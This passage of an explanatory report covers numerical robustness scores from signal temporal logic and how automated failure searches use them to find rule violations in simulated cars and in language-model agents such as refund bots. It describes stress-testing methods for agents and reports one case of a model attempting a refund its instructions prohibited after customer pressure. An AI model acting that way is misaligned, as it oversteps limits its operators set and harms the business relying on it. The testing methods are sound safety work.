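# Quantitative behavioral specifications for language agents, and how failure searches use and exploit them

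## What is a quantitative behavioral specification, and why does a failure search need one?

A quantitative behavioral specification is a rule for how an AI agent should behave that assigns a number to each record of its behavior. The number measures how close the agent came to breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it. Engineers who test cars and aircraft have long used such numbers to direct automatic searches for failures. Researchers now build similar searches for agents that run on language models, where the rules are often about words rather than speeds or distances.

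A language agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as a database lookup or a payment function. The model writes a call to one of them, the surrounding software executes it, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and driving among the areas where such agents already operate, and stresses that many of their actions are irreversible. For example, an agent that issues a wrong refund has already moved the money.

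Customer service is a convenient case to study because companies write their policies down. The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) placed agents in a simulated shop and airline, each with a database, tools and a policy document. A second language model played the customer. In its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent's instructions allow it to either send the user a message or make a tool call at each turn.

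### Traces, scenarios and specifications

The target is the agent under test. Its trace is the full record of one run: the messages, the tool calls, the tool results and their order. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the term in much the same way and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the database or other environment when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

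The rules a tester can check depend on what the tester records. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keep a list of tool calls with their inputs, outputs and the state of the tools, which is enough to check a rule about refunds. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, see only the user's messages and the agent's replies, so they would miss a refund that the agent issued without mentioning it.

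The scenario is the situation the tester gives the target: the target's instructions, the simulated user, the tools and what the tools return. In one scenario that Kamath and colleagues took from the τ-bench materials, a customer wants to return a whole order and have the refund sent to a PayPal account, although they paid by credit card. The simulated customer is instructed to call a refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, tried to send the refund to PayPal even though its instructions prohibited this. Changing the customer's tone or the value of the order creates a new scenario.

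A specification assigns a verdict, a score or both to every trace. The verdict is a yes-or-no answer to whether the trace breaks the rule. A predicate is the smallest checkable statement inside a specification, such as "the refund is at most $200". Some widely used agent tests give only a verdict. For example, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reuses τ-bench tasks, whose binary reward compares the database at the end of the conversation with the expected state. An agent that nearly reaches that state gets the same zero as one that does nothing.

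### A refund agent with three rules

Consider a customer-service agent that can look up orders, check identities and pay refunds. Its owner wants it to obey three rules:

- **R1:** check the customer's identity before any refund.
- **R2:** refunds in one conversation total at most $200.
- **R3:** do not mislead the customer about company policy.

Real tests mix rules of these kinds. Kamath and colleagues formalize a shop policy that requires the agent to identify the user before it opens an order. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test requires an identity check and a refund of at most $100, and uses a model to grade whether the agent's reply is based on the policy it looked up.

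R1 rests on an order of events, R2 on a number and R3 on a meaning. A short program can settle R1 and R2 by reading the tool calls. R3 needs a reader, and in most current work that reader is a judge: a language model that scores the trace against a rubric, which is a written description with a scale. Suppose the judge rates misleading statements out of 10, where a higher score is worse and 7 or more is a failure. One run of the agent then looks like this:

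| Rule | Rests on | What the trace contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | an order of events | identity checked at turn 3, refund at turn 5 | not broken |
| R2 | a number | $180 refunded | not broken |
| R3 | a meaning | judge's score of 4 out of 10 | not broken |

The trace breaks no rule. A specification with only pass-or-fail verdicts would give it the same result as a conversation in which the customer asked about opening hours and left. But any further refund above $20 would have broken R2, and three more points from the judge would have broken R3. It is harder to say how close the agent came to breaking R1, because the identity check came two turns before the refund, and it is not obvious that two turns are safer than one.

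### The search loop

A failure search varies the scenario automatically in order to find traces that break a specification. Control engineers call the same activity falsification. The search repeats four steps until it finds a failure or runs out of budget:

1. Propose a scenario.
2. Run the target in it and record the trace.
3. Score the trace.
4. Use that score, together with the earlier ones, to choose the next scenario.

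*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the task formally for machines controlled by software. In this report's terms, x is a scenario, f(x) is the trace it leads to and ψ is the specification. Falsification looks for any x for which f(x) violates ψ. To guide the search, the tester picks a cost function c and a threshold ε such that c(x) < ε exactly when the trace violates ψ. The tester can then search for a failure by minimizing c(x).

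The survey distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how often failures happen. Falsification can turn up a failure that hardly any real customer would provoke, and the number of failures it finds doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Corso and colleagues also treat f as a fixed function, whereas a language agent can respond differently to the same scenario on two occasions, so a single run may be a poor guide to what the scenario can lead to.

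*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) includes a simulated car example that shows how a numerical score helps in step 4. The rule is that the car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The scores come from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. When the throttle is fully open early on and closed afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within that window and the score is +0.42. When the throttle is fully open throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.21, a violation. A pass/fail verdict alone would not distinguish the +0.42 run from one in which the car never moved. The score shows that the run came close to a violation, so a search has good reason to keep that input and hold the throttle open longer.

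*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to applications built on language models. It describes each test by features such as how polite the user is, how much slang the request contains and what kind of restaurant a driver wants. A language model turns a set of features into a request, the application answers, and a fitness function scores the answer. An evolutionary algorithm then recombines and alters the features of the tests whose answers scored worst.

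The guide score is the number that steers step 4, but a different measure can decide whether a failure counts. In STELLAR's safety tests, a judge scores each answer between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe) during the search, and a separate yes-or-no judgment afterwards decides which tests failed. Sorokin and colleagues explain that a binary output is not enough during the search because the optimizer needs continuous feedback.

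### Why a verdict gives the search nothing to follow

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 breaks a rule and that the tester draws scenarios at random. The first failure then takes 10,000 runs on average. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 90% after 1,000 runs and 37% after 10,000. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure needs about 30,000 runs.

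*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to STELLAR, executed roughly 900 tests in each two-hour run. At that pace, 30,000 tests would take almost three days, and a refund conversation with several turns and tool calls would probably take longer than one of the single requests in that study.

Failures this rare still matter because deployment is much larger than testing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples developers might check before release with the billions of queries a deployed model may handle each day. An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 conversations will break it about 100 times a day if it holds a million conversations daily. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, expect that testing will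 rarely surface a harmful behavior that occurs once in a million runs, but that the behavior will almost inevitably appear after release.

A yes-or-no rule also prevents the search from learning from passing runs. Suppose the refund agent pays out $15, $90 and $195 in three conversations. All three pass, so the search has no reason to build its next scenario from the third conversation rather than the first, and step 4 becomes another random draw. If the score is the total refunded, the search can rank the three runs, keep what was particular to the $195 conversation (a second damaged item, say, or a more insistent customer) and take it further in the next scenario.

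Verdicts can be useful feedback in some settings. Lin and colleagues choose among ways of altering a test, such as leaving out a required detail, and their method learns which alterations to prefer partly from whether the agent passed. But they assume that faults are rare, and as long as every verdict is a pass, the verdicts give the method no basis for preferring one alteration over another. A tester can also run one scenario many times and use the share of failing runs as a graded score. This works if some scenarios fail one time in five, but if even the worst scenario fails once in 10,000 runs, a few dozen repetitions will nearly always find no failures.

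The same difficulty appears when researchers train a model to do the searching. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains "investigator" models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behavior in a target model. For behaviors described by a rubric, the reward is the log probability that a judge model assigns to the wanted answer, and this reward can rise before the behavior fully appears. In a later talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the speaker reports that the reward signal was still sparse for very rare behaviors and that the team developed a smoother one.

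Guidance has also helped in experiments, but failures were common in them. STELLAR exposed on average 2.5 times more failures than the methods it was compared with, which included random search. In the follow-up, which ran over a million tests, guided searches beat random and combinatorial testing in nearly all of 18 configurations. In STELLAR's reported results, between 24% and 80% of its tests failed, depending on the model and the task, so the search had plenty of failures to learn from even without near misses. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the case for graded scores rests mainly on the reasoning above, which holds only if near misses exist and the score registers them.

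### Two demands on one score

A search needs a score that guides it towards failures. When a change to the scenario brings the agent closer to breaking a rule, the score should move in the right direction.

The rule's author also needs the specification to count as failures only what the author meant to count. A false failure is a trace that the specification marks as a failure but that the author, on reading it, would not. Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. The model failed the test as written but served the customer better than the expected solution would have. Lin and colleagues found a more ordinary problem in the tests generated by an earlier tool, AgentEval. Between 22% and 36% of those tests required behavior that nothing in the agent's prompt, tool code or knowledge base defined.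 An agent that fails such a test may not have broken any policy.

The two demands are compatible for R2, because the dollar total is easy for a search to follow and is also what the owner cares about. They may conflict for R3. A tester could score R3 by counting the policy figures that the agent misquotes, which is simple and repeatable, but an agent can quote every figure correctly and still leave a customer believing that no refund is possible. A judge's score comes closer to what the owner meant by "mislead", but a search can exploit it by finding scenarios that raise the score without making the agent any more misleading.

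## How does signal temporal logic turn a rule into a number?

Signal temporal logic grew out of linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced into system design to describe how a program should behave over time. The smallest statements in linear temporal logic are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". Formulas combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" and the time operators "next", "until", "eventually" (at some later step) and "always". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list some useful combinations. "Always eventually in the kitchen" requires a robot to keep returning there. "Always, if there is a request, eventually a response" applies to any number of requests. "Until" can set the order of events, as in R1, which requires the identity check to come before any refund.

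Linear temporal logic counts steps rather than seconds, and its answer is yes or no. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed signal temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or temperature. Its predicates are inequalities of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the list of measured signals and f is any function that returns a number. For example, "speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. The operators carry time bounds:

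- **G[a,b] φ** (always): φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- **F[a,b] φ** (eventually): φ holds at some moment in that window.
- **φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂** (until): φ₂ becomes true at some moment in the window, and φ₁ holds up to then.

The 2004 version of signal temporal logic could only classify a signal as satisfying or violating a rule. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) defined a numerical margin for a closely related logic, metric temporal logic. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler restated this margin for signal temporal logic and added a second one, measured in time.

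### The definition

ρ(φ, t) is the robustness value of formula φ at time t. Its definition is recursive, so a program scores the predicates first and then works outwards through the formula.

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)), the margin |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
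| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the largest, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′) |

The score of a whole trace is its value at time 0. An "and" takes the lowest value among its parts, because one broken part breaks the whole, and an "or" takes the highest, because one satisfied part is enough. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) explains that "always" works like an "and" over every moment in the window and "eventually" like an "or". "If φ₁ then φ₂" is shorthand for "not φ₁, or φ₂", so its value is the larger of −ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t).

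The rule G[0,20](speed ≤ 120) requires a car's speed to stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds. At each moment, the predicate's margin is 120 minus the speed. The "always" operator, G, takes the smallest margin, which occurs when the speed peaks. A run that peaks at 112 therefore scores 120 − 112 = +8, and one that peaks at 123 scores −3.

The rule that the car must reach 60 within 10 seconds is written F[0,10](speed ≥ 60). The operator F, "eventually", takes the largest margin in that time, so a car that peaks at 66 scores +6 and one that peaks at 55 scores −5.

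"Until" is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a following car must stay at or below 50 until the car in front reaches 60, and this has to happen within 10 seconds. The simulator records both speeds once a second, and the front car first reaches 60 at 7 seconds:

| Moment | Front car's speed, margin over 60 | Follower's top speed so far, margin under 50 | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 60, 0 | 40, +10 | 0 |
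| 8 s | 63, +3 | 45, +5 | +3 |
| 9 s | 65, +5 | 48, +2 | +2 |
| 10 s | 66, +6 | 52, −2 | −2 |

Each row treats one moment as the point where the obligation ends. The best row gives the score, +3.

Rules can also nest one time operator inside another. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues) considers a system that must grant every request within 2 seconds. A request or a grant occurs when its signal reaches 4, so the rule is G(if req ≥ 4 then F[0,2](gnt ≥ 4)). In the paper's trace, the requests are pulses of height 5 and the grant signal never rises above 1. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of the values of "not A" and B. During a pulse, the request condition has a margin of +1, so "not A" is worth −1. The "eventually" part is worth 1 − 4 = −3, so the larger value is −1. "Always" takes the lowest value over the whole trace, which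 is also −1 because the value between pulses is positive.

The system missed its target by 3, yet the score is −1, because lowering the requests by 1 would also have satisfied the rule. Ferrère and colleagues consider this counterintuitive, and it is one of several ways the minimum and maximum can mislead a search.

### Two guarantees and what they assume

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the robustness value is sound, meaning that a positive value implies the trace satisfies the formula and a negative value implies it violates it. Zero can mean either. For example, a car that peaks at exactly 120 scores 0 under both "at most 120", which it satisfies, and "below 120", which it violates. The proof follows the recursion. The smaller of two numbers is positive only when both are, just as an "and" is true only when both parts are. The other operators work similarly.

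Soundness requires only that each predicate's number has the right sign. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* includes a score that gives every true predicate +100 and every false one −100. This score is sound but carries no more information than the true-or-false verdict.

Chen and colleagues also tested an unsound score, which replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. Searches using this score found no violations in five test problems, although each had at least one. The score's values changed during the search but stayed positive, which Chen and colleagues suspect is why the search passed over real violations.

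The other guarantee is that small enough changes to the signal don't change the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. If a trace has a nonzero score r, every signal less than |r| away from it gets the same verdict. The run that peaked at 112 scores +8, so any run whose speed differs from it by less than 8 at every moment also obeys the limit. The score is built from minimums and maximums of the predicates' margins, so if every margin changes by less than 8, the score also changes by less than 8 and stays positive.

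For this guarantee, Fainekos and Pappas require a metric, which is a distance that is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions and is never longer than a route through a third point. We can define a metric on any collection of objects by setting the distance to 0 between identical objects and 1 between different ones. But every predicate then scores +1 or −1 (unless it is true everywhere or nowhere), and the guarantee covers only signals identical to the original. The guarantee becomes useful when nearby signals are similar in a way the engineer cares about. Speeds of 112 and 113 are similar in this way, but two messages that differ by one word may not be.

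The score can also depend on how the engineer scales the inequality. Writing the speed limit as 10 × (120 − speed) ≥ 0 changes no verdict, but it turns the score of +8 into +80. Donzé and Maler account for this by measuring perturbations in the predicate's own values, so a score of +80 means the verdict stays the same if the rescaled quantity changes by less than 80. Fainekos and Pappas instead score a predicate by the distance from the current state to the edge of the region where the predicate holds, which does not depend on how the engineer writes the inequality.

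The score can also understate how safe a trace is. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. But the recursion measures the distance to the nearest edge of each range separately, gets 1 for both, and returns 1. When a trace satisfies a rule built only from predicates, "and" and "always", such as the speed limit, the score equals the true distance.

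Finally, the guarantee depends on the distance between traces, not between the scenarios that produce them. A tester can't infer from a score of +8 that a slightly different throttle setting also satisfies the rule without knowing that similar settings produce similar speeds. Fainekos and Pappas make this condition explicit. If small disturbances keep every trace within δ of the original and the score exceeds δ, all those traces satisfy the rule. Because a simulator records only samples, they also add limits on how far the signal may move between samples.

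### Margin in value and margin in time

The scores so far measure how far a quantity is from its threshold, so they may not reflect how close an event came to its deadline. Suppose two cars must reach 60 within 10 seconds, and both reach a top speed of 66 in that time. One passes 60 after 3 seconds and the other after 9.8 seconds, and both then stay above it. Both score +6, but a quarter-second delay would make the second car fail.

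Donzé and Maler therefore define a margin in time. For a single predicate, the margin is how long the predicate has already had its current truth value, or how long it will keep it, with a minus sign when the predicate is false. The rules for "not", "and" and the time operators stay the same. The first car now has a margin of 7 seconds against delay, and the second has 0.2 seconds. The guarantee is now that delaying events by less than the margin does not change the verdict.

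Requiring a larger margin in value can reduce the margin in time. The second car has 0.2 seconds to spare at a threshold of 60, but less if the engineer wants it to exceed 60 by a few units. Donzé and Maler account for this by computing the time margin separately for each value margin. For the refund agent, the time margin would be the two turns between the identity check and the refund.

### Falsification as minimization

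A falsification search looks for an input whose trace has a robustness value below zero, which means the trace violates the rule φ. If M(u) is the trace that the simulator produces from input u, the search minimizes ρ(φ, M(u), 0) over all permitted inputs u.

An input such as a throttle pedal's position over 50 seconds can vary in infinitely many ways. Tools therefore choose its values at a few control points and fill in the values between them. In the speed-limit benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, seven throttle settings and three brake settings describe the whole input, so the optimizer searches over ten numbers.

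Breach and S-TaLiRo are the two established toolboxes. Both run in MATLAB, compute the robustness value of each simulated trace and pass it to an optimizer. The nested minimums and maximums make the score jagged, with many local low points, so most tools use optimizers that need no derivatives. Breach defaults to Nelder-Mead, which keeps a small set of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst one. Other tools use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local low point, or Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tests where a low score looks likely.

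Chen and colleagues measured how much the size of the robustness value helps, beyond its sign, by running Breach with either the ordinary value or the constant ±100 score and the same optimizer. With the ordinary value, Breach found a violation of a car speed-limit rule within 300 simulations in 8 of 10 attempts. With the constant score, it found none. On six other rules about the same car, it found a violation in every attempt with either score, and the constant score was faster on average for three of them, needing 8 simulations instead of 34 on a rule about first gear, for example. The size of the value seems to matter most when violations are hard to find by chance.

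### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems, offers a broader comparison. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight falsification tools, each of which had ten attempts per rule and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Khandait used a separate validator to check the submitted inputs for the benchmarks it supported.

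Two rules about the same simulated car show how much the results depend on the rule. The speed rule requires the car to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. The gear rule requires it to stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The table gives the number of successful attempts and the average number of simulations per successful attempt, for inputs that stay constant between fixed times.

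| Tool | How it chooses inputs | Speed limit | Gear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | at random | 0/10 | 10/10, 47.9 |
| ARIsTEO | searches a cheap imitation of the simulator | 0/10 | 10/10, 31.4 |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing on a blended score | 0/10 | 10/10, 119.0 |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10/10, 30.7 | 10/10, 23.3 |
| ForeSee | tree search over the parts of the formula | 8/10, 472.6 | 10/10, 40.4 |
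| GLLMPro | the language model GPT-5 | 10/10, 1 | 10/10, 161 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimization | 5/10, 1,131.7 | 10/10, 37.4 |

Random testing found no violation of the speed limit in 15,000 simulations. Part-X, another optimizer in Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of possible inputs violate a rule, and its estimate for the speed limit was at most about 0.06%. It found a violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 30.5 simulations. Random testing finds a violation of the gear rule within about 50 simulations, and several of the guided searches did no better.

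The organizers named no winner because the tools differ in setup effort and in the rules they support. For instance, the results for Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimizer come from a budget of 1,500 simulations shared across all ten rules about the car. ATheNA's score combines the robustness value with a formula that engineers wrote by hand for each rule after studying the model. For the gear rule, the engineers gave the robustness value no weight.

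A search that finds no violation is weak evidence of safety, even with a good score. None of the tools entered in 2026 found a violation of a rule about the pressure in a steam condenser. But FReaK, which was not entered that year, had found one in all ten attempts in 2025, after an average of 45 simulations.

### A language model as the optimizer

GPT-5 broke the speed limit on its first try in every attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, to study why this can happen. The tool prompts a language model for one input at a time, simulates the input, scores it and adds the result to the prompt, which lists the ten latest tries. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the optimizer, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 rules against the tools in the 2025 competition, including two ties. It was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, while the other tools were allowed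 1,500.

On six rules, the model's first input caused a violation in all ten attempts. The model had not seen any scores yet, so the robustness value confirmed these violations but did not guide the model to them. A smaller open model's written reasoning about the speed limit shows how a model can choose such an input without scores: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." An ordinary optimizer is given ten unnamed numbers and must find the throttle's effect by trial and error.

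To find out which information helped, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues started with a prompt that contained only numbered inputs and their scores, and added to it in three steps:

1. The formula and the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "speed".
2. The values of the output signals at several times during each run.
3. The critical time, which is the moment in the trace that determines the score, with the signal values at that moment.

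The critical time for the speed limit is when the speed peaks. For a nested rule, the tool traces each minimum or maximum to the part that supplied it, until it reaches one predicate at one moment. In one example, slightly lowering the signal at that moment reduced the score from 0.6 to 0.54.

This comparison used a cheaper model, GPT-5 nano. The low-revs rule in the table requires the car to stay below 50 for 8 seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. The convoy rule concerns the gaps between five cars following one another and nests several time operators.

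| Prompt contains | Speed limit | Low-revs rule | Convoy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs and scores | 9/10, 25.2 | 5/10, 60.2 | 10/10, 12.0 |
| + formula and names | 10/10, 1.4 | 9/10, 50.7 | 5/10, 59.0 |
| + output values | 10/10, 1.4 | 10/10, 14.2 | 4/10, 49.5 |
| + critical time | 10/10, 1.2 | 10/10, 9.3 | 7/10, 29.0 |

For the speed limit, giving the model names and the formula produced nearly all of the improvement. The low-revs rule is harder to reason out in advance because the driver has to gain speed early while keeping the revs down. For that rule, showing the model what the car had done in earlier runs helped most. Fuller prompts improved the search for most rules but made it worse for the convoy rule, so a language model can evidently be distracted by context that a numerical optimizer never receives.

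The competition counts simulations, which favors a method that spends a long time computing between them. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per step on the car benchmark, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that it costs much more than a classical optimizer. They recommend the method mainly when each simulation is expensive.

LLM-Falsifier with GPT-5 mini never found a violation of the rules about first and fourth gear, which other tools broke easily. FReaK, for example, needed fewer than ten simulations on average for each. Gears change in whole steps, so the robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the inputs vary, and the model gets no sign that it is getting closer to a violation.

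## Where does the score mislead a search even in cars and aircraft?

Flat scores, as in the gear rules, are one way a search can go wrong. With other rules, the score changes but leads the search away from violations, or towards violations that no engineer would want to fix. Researchers have proposed repairs for each problem, but some repairs cause new problems.

### Different units in one rule

Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm). In one run the speed peaks at 112 and the engine at 4,450 rpm, so the margins are 8 and 300. The score for "and" is the smaller margin, so it is 8. If the next input pushes the engine to 4,700 rpm and the speed again peaks at 112, the engine's margin falls to 50 but the score is still 8. The search uses the score, which doesn't reflect that the engine is now close to its limit.

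One remedy is to divide each margin by its limit, which gives 6.7% for speed and 6.3% for the engine. The engine now sets the score, so the search tries to break a different part of the rule, even though no verdict has changed. Measuring engine speed in thousands of revolutions would have the same effect, because the engine's margin would be 0.3.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. It also affects "or", where only the larger value counts. In their example, the speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. At each moment, the value is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm the engine term is 1,000, so no realistic speed changes the score.

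Their method avoids combining the two numbers at all. It treats the choice of which part to attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. Each part of the rule is one machine, and the method repeats these steps:

1. Pick one part of the rule, such as the speed limit.
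2. Propose an input, using only the earlier scores for that part.
3. Simulate the input and score the trace on that part.
4. Update the reward for that part.

The reward is the highest score so far minus the latest score, divided by the highest score, so the units cancel out. If the search has cut the speed margin from 40 to 8, the reward for the speed limit is 0.8. If it has cut the engine margin from 1,000 to 300, the reward for the engine limit is 0.7. One version of the method, UCB1, returns to parts it has tried less often by adding a bonus of c√(2 ln(k−1)/N) to each part's average reward, where k is the current step, N is how often the method has tried that part and c is a constant.

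Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Breach, which used the ordinary robustness value. One of their rules requires a simulated car to stay below a speed limit and below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. They scaled the speed and its limit together by several factors, which doesn't change whether a run satisfies the rule. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts, averaged over five speed limits from 133 to 137.

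| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit method (UCB1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

An engineer might multiply the speed by 10 to bring the two quantities to a similar scale, but doing so made Breach almost useless. Zhang and colleagues watched the runs and found that Breach was searching for a way to break the engine limit, which is impossible in this model. Dividing the speed by 100 worked well because the speed margin became so small that it nearly always set the score. The best scaling depends on which part of the rule the car can break, which is usually what the tester is running the search to find out.

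On average, the bandit method also had more successes than Breach in all 11 groups of rules that kept their original units. So far it handles only rules with two parts joined by a single "and" or "or".

### Only the worst moment counts

Suppose one car touches 112 for an instant and otherwise drives at 50, while another cruises at 112 for the whole 20 seconds. Under a limit of 120, both score +8, because the score is the smallest margin at any point in the run. But the second car is easier to push over the limit, since a brief extra burst of acceleration at almost any time could do it, while the first car would need the burst at the right moment.

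An average over time would use every moment, but a plain average is not sound. If a rule must always hold and its values at four moments are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1, the trace breaks the rule although the average is +0.35. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the sign correct by averaging differently when the rule holds and when it fails. They scale every signal to lie between −1 and 1 and give the predicate s ≥ π the value η = (s − π)/2. The values η₁ to η_N, for N parts or N moments, then combine as follows:

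| Operator | Case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | all values positive | [(1+η₁) × … × (1+η_N)]^(1/N) − 1 |
| "and", "always" | otherwise | the sum of the negative values, divided by N |
| "or", "eventually" | at least one value positive | the sum of the positive values, divided by N |
| "or", "eventually" | otherwise | 1 − [(1−η₁) × … × (1−η_N)]^(1/N) |

The four moments above now score −0.1/4 = −0.025, which correctly signals a violation.

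The same researchers extended the score to continuous time, so that a violation can't slip between two samples. In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019), integrals replace the sums and products. For "always" between times a and b, the score is

exp[ (1/(b−a)) ∫ ln(1 + η(τ)) dτ ] − 1

when every value is positive, and

(1/(b−a)) ∫ min(η(τ), 0) dτ

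otherwise. Mehdipour and colleagues prove that both the discrete and the continuous score are sound. They point out that an earlier averaged score, Discrete Average Space Robustness, is not, because it can be positive when the trace breaks the rule.

Smooth approximations can also get the score's sign wrong. A common one replaces the maximum with (1/β) ln(e^(βη₁) + … + e^(βη_N)), where a larger β gives a closer match. With β = 5 and two values of −0.1, the result is about +0.04, so an "or" condition appears true although both of its parts are false.

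Averaging can also make the score overstate the margin of safety. The discrete-time paper says that no disturbance smaller than its score can change the verdict. But by its formula, two requirements with values of 0.2 and 1 score 0.55 together, and lowering both values by 0.3 would violate the first. Averaging can also misrank runs. A run with values of 0.01 and 1 scores 0.42, while a run with values of 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.3. A search that minimizes this score would build on the second run, although the first is much nearer to a violation.

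The continuous-time paper tests falsification on a simulated car that had to keep its engine at or below 4,000 rpm and its speed at or below 100 for 30 seconds. The search found its first violation after 35 evaluations with the ordinary score and after 56 with the averaged one. The averaged score eventually led to a more severe violation, because it kept rewarding the search for exceeding both limits by more and for longer. This helps an engineer who wants to see the worst case, but the test gives no reason to expect averaging to find rare failures sooner.

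### Rules that hold because nothing happened

The rule "If a request arrives, respond within 2 seconds" holds in every run without a request. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Likewise, the refund agent obeys R1 in every conversation without a refund. A tester could run thousands of such conversations without finding a violation and still not learn whether the agent checks identities.

The robustness value can make these runs look especially safe. Under the rule that speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm, a parked car idling at 800 rpm scores 3,200, while a car at 4,100 rpm and a speed of 25 scores 5. Here the score falls as the revs rise, so a search can still reach the runs that test the rule. If the trigger is a shift into third gear, the score may not guide the search until the shift happens.

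Dokhanchi and colleagues (2017) developed a falsification method for request-response rules that accounts for vacuity. Zhang and colleagues say that this method and Ferrère and colleagues' interface-aware logic both need the engineer to declare explicitly how inputs and outputs should count, while their own bandit method handles a similar masking problem without that declaration.

For the rule "if a request arrives, respond", the bandit method chooses between scoring the response only at moments when a request is present and scoring the request only at moments when the response is missing. A negative value in either case proves a violation. But a run without any request leaves no moments at which to score the response. The method therefore assumes that the search can easily produce a request and a missing response separately, and that the hard part is getting them to coincide. Zhang and colleagues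 found that this assumption held for many of their benchmark rules. Where requests are rare, the tester should at least count how many runs contained one before drawing conclusions from a search that found no violations.

### Inputs that no driver would use

A search can also find a real violation by unrealistic means. In the simulated car, nothing stops the optimizer from pressing the throttle and the brake at the same time. Zhang (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, ran Breach without any constraint on the pedals. Breach broke a 30-second speed limit of 120 in all 30 attempts, but 29 of those inputs pressed both pedals together at some point. Across all 13 rules about the car, Breach found 264 violations, of which only 3 never involved pressing both pedals together. Allowing both pedals as long as at least one is only lightly pressed raised that number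 to 21.

The paper tests three ways to keep the search within a constraint ψ while it tries to break a rule φ:

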